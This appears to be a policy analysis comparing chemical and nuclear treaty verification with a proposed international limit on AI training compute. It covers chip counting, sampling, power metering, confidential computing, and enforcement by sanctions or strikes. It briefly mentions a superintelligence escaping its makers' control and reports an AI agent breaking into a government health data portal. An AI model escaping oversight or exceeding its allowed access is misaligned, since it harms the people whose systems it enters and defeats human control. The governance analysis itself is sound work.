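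Both inspection systems are cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The OPCW has about 500 staff and spends roughly €80 million a year. IAEA safeguards cost roughly €150 million a year before voluntary contributions, and the whole agency, which also promotes nuclear medicine and power, has about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. Together, the OPCW and IAEA safeguards budgets would buy about 8,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices.

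### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards three years later. It kept its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, where IAEA inspectors checked it about twice a year. They correctly found the material in place each time. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on a secret bomb programme, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors did not see that work because Iraq's safeguards agreement gave them access only to agreed points in the declared buildings.

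Iraq's main secret enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, separated uranium with large electromagnets. American engineers had abandoned this method soon after the Second World War, so few analysts were looking for it. Coalition forces bombed the site during the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was for. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country, and satellite photographs and an engineer who had defected helped them decide where to look. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

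In 1995, after another defection, inspectors learned that Iraq had also tried to use its declared material for a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha and build a weapon before the inspectors could stop it. The war interrupted the work.

Much of the Additional Protocol responds to specific failures in Iraq. It gave inspectors wider access because Iraq had hidden work within walking distance of the buildings they inspected, and it required export reports because Iraq had bought centrifuge parts from European firms. Inspectors had also found that samples wiped from surfaces could reveal work that Iraq denied, so the protocol let them take such samples in more places.

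Inspectors have rarely found a secret site without help. An Iranian exile group revealed Natanz, Western intelligence agencies exposed Fordow, and Israeli intelligence identified the reactor in the Syrian desert that Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea is the best counterexample. In 1992 the IAEA's own laboratory work showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, though the agency then relied on American satellite images to locate two suspected waste sites.

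Libya's undeclared mustard shells came to light in 2011, when the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi reported them. After Syria's government changed, experts visited 20 locations there from March 2025, and at least two may be places the old government should have declared (OPCW, 2026). Inspectors can also lose access to sites they already know. The IAEA stopped all its field checks in Iran in February because of the war (IAEA, 2026).

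### Challenge inspections

The CWC's challenge inspections let parties act on a tip-off about any site, declared or not. Under Article IX, the accused party has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council has only 12 hours to stop a request it finds frivolous or abusive. The accused party learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country.

Under Part X of the Verification Annex, the host must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. Until then, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles other than private cars. Once inside, they normally have up to 84 hours.

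Under an arrangement called managed access, the host may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Suppose a government suspects that a missile factory in another country is making the nerve agent VX. The factory's managers may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off the computers. They may ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. They may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. If they keep inspectors out of part of the site, they must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion some other way.

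Managed access works in a missile factory because an inspector can test a drain for VX without learning how the missile works. In an AI data centre, the same computers hold the secrets and the evidence, so an operator who logged them off would remove what the inspectors had come to check. The timetable is also too slow. A state can take up to 108 hours to let inspectors in, and traces of nerve agent are hard to clean up in that time, but an operator could delete a training record in minutes.

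No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty came into force in 1997, though the OPCW still trains for them. The most likely reason is that a request is risky for the accuser. It may have to reveal how it knows, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim that they have cleared it, even if it spent the 108 hours removing evidence. The accused could demand access to the accuser's defence laboratories in return. Governments have also found easier ways to investigate. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples taken on British soil, and Russia could not obstruct this.

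### What an AI inspector could count

An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The power lines and cooling plant are hard to hide. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls this kind of monitoring "moderately transparent". He writes that once other governments have identified a data centre, an agreement could also require it to produce logs of how its computers have been used.

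Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. A cluster of 3,200 H100s draws about 4.5 megawatts, as many factories do, and 16 H100s draw about as much as three home car chargers. Satellite analysts would probably find the largest site, often miss the 3,200-chip cluster and never notice the 16 chips.

Inspectors could also count chips, which in one respect would be easier than measuring uranium. Chips are separate items, like the fuel assemblies at a power reactor, so inspectors would not have to allow for losses, as they do for uranium dust left in pipes. Since very few companies make the best chips, an inspectorate could record serial numbers at the factory and check them again in the data centre.

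However, even a small gap in the count would matter a lot. If the world had 5 million H100-equivalents and inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of them, someone who gathered the missing 50,000 in one place could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit above which MIRI's draft bans new training, in under six hours. Chips sold before the recording began would be even harder to trace. Judging by the CWC, governments' own trade reports would not fill the gap. In the declarations for 2023, 567 of the 807 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between parties showed discrepancies. Serial numbers should be more reliable than tonnages, but only if they are reported honestly.

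### Copied weights, ideas and small clusters

Nuclear accountancy works because removing uranium from a plant leaves a shortfall in the plant's inventory. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so inspectors have no shortfall to find. Even if they found a forbidden copy, they could not show that no others existed, which is why Barnett would rather prevent the model from being trained.

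*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests one partial remedy in a footnote. Special chips or devices on the cables might show that a model had never left a controlled set of machines. The model's weights would stay encrypted, and only other chips with the same protections could decrypt them. This might work for a new model that its developer had confined from the first day of training, but it would not help with models whose weights are already public.

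Ideas are equally hard to trace, as is any work that takes only a few chips. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their study, partly because checking it would require intrusive inspections of small clusters and even consumer hardware. They note that this leaves a gap, since a powerful model might be dangerous even when only a few people run it.

### Checking what a known data centre computes

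Finding a data centre does not tell inspectors whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. The study by Baker and colleagues, a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 interviews with experts, is one of the most detailed attempts to solve this. They divide the problem into four checks:

- The developer produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims.
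- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- The declared work accounts for all the computing done in known data centres.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules.

A cheater would target the weakest of the four checks, so making the other three strong would add little. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four.

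| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the chip | Chips log traces of their own activity | The inspector has to trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters estimate total activity, and inspectors re-run some of the declared work | Small violations fit within the error |
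| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on each other's projects | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them soon. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on many problems, including designing the taps and sensors and building small clusters that both sides trust.

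Suppose a company says that its 100,000 chips served customers for all 720 hours of a month, but it actually used three of those hours to train a model past 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors choose 20 hours at random and re-run the recorded work on a trusted cluster. Even if they always recognise a false record, they have about an 8 per cent chance of choosing one of the three hours. For a 90 per cent chance, they would have to re-run more than half the month's work, which would take a trusted cluster more than half the size of the company's own.

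Power meters have a similar problem. Ten thousand H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors could estimate that total from power use to within 5 per cent, the uncertainty would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to hide a forbidden run. With 100,000 chips, their estimate would have to be accurate to within 0.4 per cent to rule one out.

Network taps look more promising for telling training from inference, because training produces far more traffic between chips. A tap would also run all the time, so inspectors would not have to visit at the right moment. But nobody has yet shown that taps would work against a government trying to fool the inspectors.

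MIRI's proposal would also require inspectors to catch smaller violations than these methods are suited to. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for thousands of chips running for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit.

### How close the tools are

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic, although they start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. They conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even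 then. These conclusions are based on the judgement of a large team, including Aaron Scher of MIRI, rather than on trials.

Under this plan, a data centre would contain simple, purpose-built devices that produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes calculated from the data. Anyone who later receives the data can recalculate the code to see whether the owner has changed anything, but the code itself reveals nothing about the data. The owner would then take the original records to a neutral data centre that both countries had checked, where software would test whether the work followed the rules and release only the result.

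Engineers have tested a small part of this. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the nonprofit OpenMined and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Each side could inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one organisation, and neither had to show its data to the other. The demonstration used confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that shields data while a program is using it. Harack thinks the approach could be used at scale today for commercial models.

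The demonstration is progress on one of Baker and colleagues' four checks, testing a declared model without exposing it. But the participants were cooperating, and it did not look for undeclared training. Harack himself warns that confidential computing was not built to resist an attack by the United States or China, which would be the main parties to a ban.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues write that the possible verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 overview, assumes substantial political will from the start. Much of the technical work depends on that assumption, because engineers need permission to install the devices.

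Secrecy may remain an obstacle even if the devices work. Daley argues that each increase in assurance can expose valuable information, and that better analysis makes this worse, because software that is good at detecting violations is also good at inferring other secrets from the same records. He compares the problem to the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over how many inspections to allow. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they agreed on did not cover underground tests.

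### Which lines inspectors could check

Large data centres are visible and chips can be counted one by one, so critics such as Horowitz and Kahn go too far when they say that AI has no equivalent of uranium for inspectors to control. They are right about weights and ideas. The harder problem is that a chip looks the same whether its work is permitted or forbidden. The table applies the evidence to the main lines in MIRI's draft. The ratings are inferences, except for the estimate by Harack and colleagues.

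| What inspectors need to know | What they could establish now | Prospects after several years' work |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a country has a very large data centre | Usually the answer, from outside | Good |
| Whether it has a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips | Sometimes, from sales records and informants | Fair for new chips, poor for old ones |
| Whether a cluster exceeds 16 H100s | Rarely, without a tip-off | Fair for new chips, poor for old ones |
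| Whether a known data centre has trained a model above 10^24 FLOP | Some evidence from logs, visits and staff | Good, if Harack and colleagues are right |
| Whether a run has crossed 10^22 FLOP, where approval begins | Little beyond the developer's word | Poor, because the run fits within measurement error |
| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Little without a tip-off | Poor |
| Whether anyone has kept a copy of forbidden weights | Only that a copy exists, if they find it | Poor, except for models confined from the start |

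A higher limit would be easier to check. At 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's figure, a forbidden run would take 100,000 chips about 12 days, and inspectors who re-ran 20 random hours would almost certainly catch part of it. But it would also permit much more powerful models, so governments would have to decide how much danger to accept in return for better evidence.

They could make that choice with better information if they tested the proposed devices against people trying to cheat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper, recommends such exercises. A company could let a separate team train harmless models using 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP on secret dates, in a data centre that otherwise served its customers. Inspectors from rival countries would use the devices to try to identify the weeks in which a model was trained. If they caught nine in ten of the runs at 10^24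 FLOP and raised few false alarms, MIRI's main limit would be enforceable at known sites. If they caught only the largest runs, the limit would have to be raised or the devices improved.

Governments could test the search for hidden clusters in the same way. A volunteer country would install between 16 and 10,000 chips in each of 50 ordinary buildings, and foreign analysts would try to find them from satellite images, electricity data and sales records. The smallest cluster they found reliably would be a sensible starting point for the size limit in a treaty.

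## Why states join, and what happens when one cheats

An inspector who found a hidden cluster of chips could only report it. Governments would have to decide how to respond, and they could do little under the treaty if the owner of the chips had never joined it. Nearly every country has joined the CWC and the NPT, but their members have often responded to cheating slowly or not at all.

### What drew states into the chemical ban

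The CWC had an easy start because the two countries with the largest stocks had already decided to get rid of them. In 1985 the US Congress ordered the army to destroy its ageing chemical weapons. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop production and cut each side's stock to 5,000 tonnes. A year later Bush promised to destroy all American chemical weapons once a treaty took effect, and to give up the right to retaliate with gas. Gas added little military power to countries with nuclear weapons, since soldiers with masks and protective suits could fight through it.

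Chemical companies also backed the treaty. The main American trade association helped negotiators work out the inspection rules, and some firms let inspectors practise at their plants. The companies had almost nothing to lose from the ban, since nerve agents have hardly any commercial market. But if the United States stayed out, members would restrict trade with it, which the association estimated could cost up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

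The trade rules tightened in April 2000, when members stopped trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. After that, each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers. Members can also get help with peaceful chemistry, which Wasil and colleagues count among the incentives to join, and with protection if someone attacks them with chemical weapons. Despite these incentives, Egypt refuses to join while Israel keeps nuclear weapons outside the NPT.

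The comparison with AI is discouraging because governments banned chemical weapons after the main owners had stopped wanting them, while many governments and companies still want the most powerful AI they can build.

### What drew states into the NPT

The NPT is closer to the AI case than the CWC is, because governments still highly valued nuclear weapons when they negotiated it. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and the Soviets especially feared a West German bomb. In August 1967 the two countries submitted identical drafts of the treaty to the disarmament talks in Geneva.

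Many countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because an ally already protected them. West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear weapons, though both took more than five years to ratify after signing. For countries without such an ally, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised in 1968 to act through the UN Security Council if anyone threatened a non-nuclear member with nuclear weapons. The promise was weak, since each of the three could veto Council action.

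After 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. In December 1994 it joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. A government that gave up the chance to build a superintelligence would probably remember this and ask who would protect it if a rival broke the agreement.

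Pressure and civilian nuclear assistance also helped persuade states to join. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programmes, and a 1992 rule among nuclear exporters made it hard to buy nuclear technology without comprehensive safeguards. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which members would get security and access to AI infrastructure and reluctant countries could face sanctions and visa bans.

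### Did the NPT itself hold back the bomb?

Only North Korea has ever left the NPT, and no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It gives two reasons the treaty might work. Inspections reduce uncertainty about what other countries are doing, which makes cheating riskier. Domestic politics can also help, for example when opponents of a weapons programme can point out that it would break a treaty.

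Because countries choose whether to join, it is hard to tell whether a treaty works. Suppose 10 out of 100 countries want a bomb, and 8 of those 10 stay outside the treaty while everyone else joins. Only 2 of the 92 members would then want a bomb, compared with all 8 non-members. The treaty would look very effective even if it had changed no country's mind.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's record with many other treaties to estimate its general willingness to make such commitments. After accounting for this willingness, they found that countries that had ratified the NPT were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than countries that had not.

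Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 earlier statistical studies of whether NPT membership reduces proliferation. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. That article also discusses whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect at all.

There are good reasons to doubt the statistical evidence that the NPT stops countries from seeking the bomb. A country's willingness to sign treaties in general may be a poor guide to whether it wants a bomb. India, for example, joined the CWC at the start but has always refused to join the NPT. Almost every country is now an NPT member, so few remain for comparison. American pressure may also have caused some governments both to ratify the treaty and to give up the bomb, in which case the statistics would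 overstate the treaty's effect.

The study is therefore moderate evidence that the NPT helped, but weak evidence of how much. It is even weaker evidence of how well an AI treaty would work, because the NPT worked alongside alliances and export controls that an AI treaty might not have.

### Unequal status and the 2026 Review Conference

Non-nuclear states accepted a lower status in 1968 partly because Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised negotiations on disarmament. The nuclear powers have cut their combined arsenals from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026, and some nuclear powers are adding warheads. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

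NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Negotiators had already weakened the text to win support. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they dropped expressions of concern about North Korea and a direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START.

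The immediate dispute was over Iran. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes an eight-page draft with a statement that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on keeping this language. Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward because he saw no consensus. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

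The review conferences' failures are weaker evidence against unequal treaties than they appear. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, though they cannot ignore them. The treaty's obligations also continue when a conference produces no final document. Over time, though, grievances can make non-nuclear states less willing to accept new duties such as the Additional Protocol.

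MIRI's draft agreement would apply the same ban to every member, but only the United States and China could amend the agreement. All members would meet every three years to review it, but the others could only make recommendations. Countries such as Brazil or Indonesia could therefore be bound by limits they had no vote on.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, although the treaty allows 18 months. In February 1993, after inspectors caught the country understating its plutonium, the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

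The NPT lets a member leave after three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice, then suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. The following year the American government considered bombing North Korea's nuclear complex, then negotiated. Under an agreement of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

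The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT and said it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993.

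The IAEA reported the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no penalty. China preferred talks, which six countries began in August. North Korea announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and in September it agreed in principle to give them up. It tested one on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, in Resolution 1718.

The Security Council imposed its first sanctions three years and nine months after North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only after the country had tested a nuclear bomb. By 2017 North Korea had tested five more. Other governments had known about the danger for most of that time, but they had no easy way to act on it, because Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

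### Syria

Syria joined the CWC because it feared an American attack. On 21 August 2013 sarin killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria submitted its papers to join on 14 September. By June 2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under inspectors' supervision.

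However, President Bashar al-Assad's government had kept part of its programme, and the attacks continued.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Attacks with chlorine begin while Syria is still handing over its declared stock | The OPCW sends a fact-finding mission |
| August 2016 | UN and OPCW investigators blame Syrian forces for two chlorine attacks | Russia and China veto UN sanctions in February 2017 |
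| April 2017 | Sarin kills more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun | The United States fires 59 missiles at a Syrian air base; in November Russia vetoes an extension of the joint investigation |
| April 2018 | A chlorine attack kills 43 people in Douma | The United States, Britain and France bomb three sites; in June OPCW members let its staff name those responsible |
| April 2020 | OPCW staff blame the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017 | In July the Executive Council gives Syria 90 days to declare everything |
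| April 2021 | Syria has missed the deadline | Members vote 87 to 15 to suspend its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW |

Syria's suspension was the first that OPCW members had imposed. It came seven years after the chlorine attacks began, and it did Assad little harm. Russia could block stronger measures in the Security Council.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited inspectors in. Syria had originally declared 26 sites, but the OPCW suspected about 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026 Syria's mission to the OPCW said that searchers had found 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions (Karabacak, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*, 2026). The bombs resembled those from a 2017 attack, and the other munitions resembled those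 from the attack of August 2013. The searchers also found materials for making sarin. *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*, from the Swiss site cash.ch, adds that inspectors recovered thousands of pages of documents.

Syrian authorities arrested 18 people and began to destroy the chemical weapons under international supervision. By September they had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In late November the OPCW's head praised Syria's cooperation, according to Ibrahim's report for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

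Without the treaty, Assad would probably have kept the 1,300 tonnes. But OPCW inspectors did not reach the hidden munitions until nearly 13 years after Syria joined, when his government had already fallen.

### Years of delay and days of training

An AI breach could move much faster than either of these cases, since a large data centre could pass MIRI's training limit within hours.

| Event | Response | Time between them |
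|---|---|---|
| Sarin attack near Damascus, August 2013 | Syria applies to join the CWC | 24 days |
| North Korea leaves the NPT, January 2003 | First UN sanctions | 3 years 9 months |
| Chlorine attacks begin in Syria, April 2014 | Members suspend Syria's rights | 7 years |
| Syria joins the CWC with an incomplete declaration, 2013 | Searchers find dozens of hidden munitions | More than 12 years |

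MIRI's draft sets shorter deadlines. An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then ordered a challenge inspection, the government would have to open the site within 24 hours. Even if the Council took no time to decide, these steps could take six days. In that time, 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or fifty times the limit.

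The world could have more than six days to stop a superintelligence. If building one took 10^27 FLOP, those chips would need about four months for the final run alone. The draft's deadlines could be short enough for that, while a response like the one to North Korea would come far too late. The deadlines help only if members are willing to act once the deadlines pass, which was the difficulty in both older cases.

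### From sanctions to force

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, if the Executive Council found a violation, it could impose closer monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions."

Protective Actions range from hacking a project's computers to seizing chips and bombing a data centre. Except in emergencies, members should first try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. An attack must be proportionate, and the attacker must publicly explain what it targeted and what would make it stop. Members may not use an attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and they promise not to retaliate against attacks that follow the rules.

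A member can attack without the Council's permission if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence. The Council reviews the attack afterwards. The target could be a country that never joined.

The draft also tries to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT as a precedent, but concede that they did not stop its weapons programme.

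### Could enforcement start a war?

Critics can object that these rules would make war more likely. Evidence of a violation would often be uncertain, because inspectors find it hard to tell what a data centre is computing. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A government could also use a weak accusation as an excuse to attack a rival's AI industry, and a review after the attack would come too late for anyone killed in it.

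The promise not to retaliate would be hard to keep. A country outside the agreement would never have made it, and a member whose data centre had just been bombed might not feel bound by it. The legal basis for such a strike is also disputed. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously.

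The danger would be greatest between the two leading members. Each could veto a finding against itself. The other would then have to accept the breach or act alone against a nuclear power. The milder penalties would work mainly against the other members.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments already use force in such cases, as the United States and Israel did against Iran in 2025, so explicit rules would at least restrain them. They also think a clear threat would deter reckless projects, so governments would rarely have to carry it out. They argue that if a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, bombing a data centre is less dangerous than letting one be built. They consider one country's success in building a superintelligence comparable in danger to a large nuclear war.

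The last argument depends almost entirely on the estimated risk. Suppose an attack on a Chinese or American data centre had a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. A government that thought the project was very likely to cause extinction might accept that risk. One that put the chance at 1 per cent would not, especially if it doubted the evidence. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about the data centre and still disagree about whether to strike it.

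Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make enforcement less violent, though their draft doesn't require them. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either side permanently disable the other's large clusters. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so a country that broke the rules would lose the use of them. Or governments could put key data centres in third countries, which could seize the centres if needed. All three would allow a response within hours and without bombs, but they would also let a rival shut down hospitals, banks or armies that had come to rely on those chips. Hackers might also find a way to use the switches.

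### Washington, Beijing and the companies

An agreement would need the United States and China, and both want to lead in AI. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted there, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

That makes a freeze hard to negotiate. China would be reluctant to accept a limit that left it permanently behind, and the United States to give up a race it thinks it is winning. MIRI's draft offers members access to AI chips, so Washington would have to relax the export controls it uses against its main rival. Beijing would have to let American inspectors into its data centres. But neither country would need to trust the other's good intentions if both believed that a superintelligence would escape its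 makers' control. Neither government has said it believes this.

The actual talks between the United States and China are far more limited. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the American account of the dialogue they agreed to in September calls its subject super intelligence, while the Chinese account calls it AI. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. Neither the dialogue nor this exchange limits what either country may build.

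Even a channel for two governments to report AI incidents to each other would need domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which ones to share. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Australia has already reported a similar incident, saying that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

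American companies have so far accepted only voluntary rules. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press reporting that month. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

AI companies have mixed interests in a ban. Chemical firms supported the CWC because it cost them little and protected their exports, whereas AI companies have raised money on the promise of ever more capable models. Nvidia would also lose much of the demand for its training chips. But MIRI's draft would protect established companies from new rivals, and a company that fears the technology cannot stop alone without losing customers to its competitors. Several AI executives have said they would slow down if others did, and a treaty could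 give them that assurance. Saying this commits them to little while no treaty exists, so they would give better evidence of sincerity by lobbying for a law with a limit that their own next model would exceed.

### Testing the response before a crisis

Historians could narrow the dispute over whether the NPT itself restrained states by reading the records of governments that considered building a bomb and gave it up, such as Sweden's and South Korea's. If officials often cited the treaty in private, the case for its independent effect would be stronger. If they discussed only American pressure and the cost of a bomb, AI negotiators should expect a treaty to achieve little without similar pressure.

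Enforcement is easier to test. American and Chinese officials could hold joint exercises in which a small team prepares evidence about an imaginary data centre, sometimes from a forbidden training run and sometimes from a harmless one that looks suspicious. The organisers would record how long the officials took to reach a joint decision and how often they recommended force against a harmless project. If decisions regularly took longer than 12 days, about the time 100,000 H100s would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP, negotiators would have to lengthen breakout time by limiting the size of linked clusters. If the officials often recommended force against harmless projects, the draft's permission to attack without the Council's approval would be too dangerous to keep.

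The incident channel will be a smaller, real-world test. An American or Chinese AI agent will probably break into a system in the other country at some point. The two governments could agree now to publish, after a delay, when one side first learned of each incident and when it told the other. A government that kept quiet about an embarrassing accident would be unlikely to admit to a forbidden training run.
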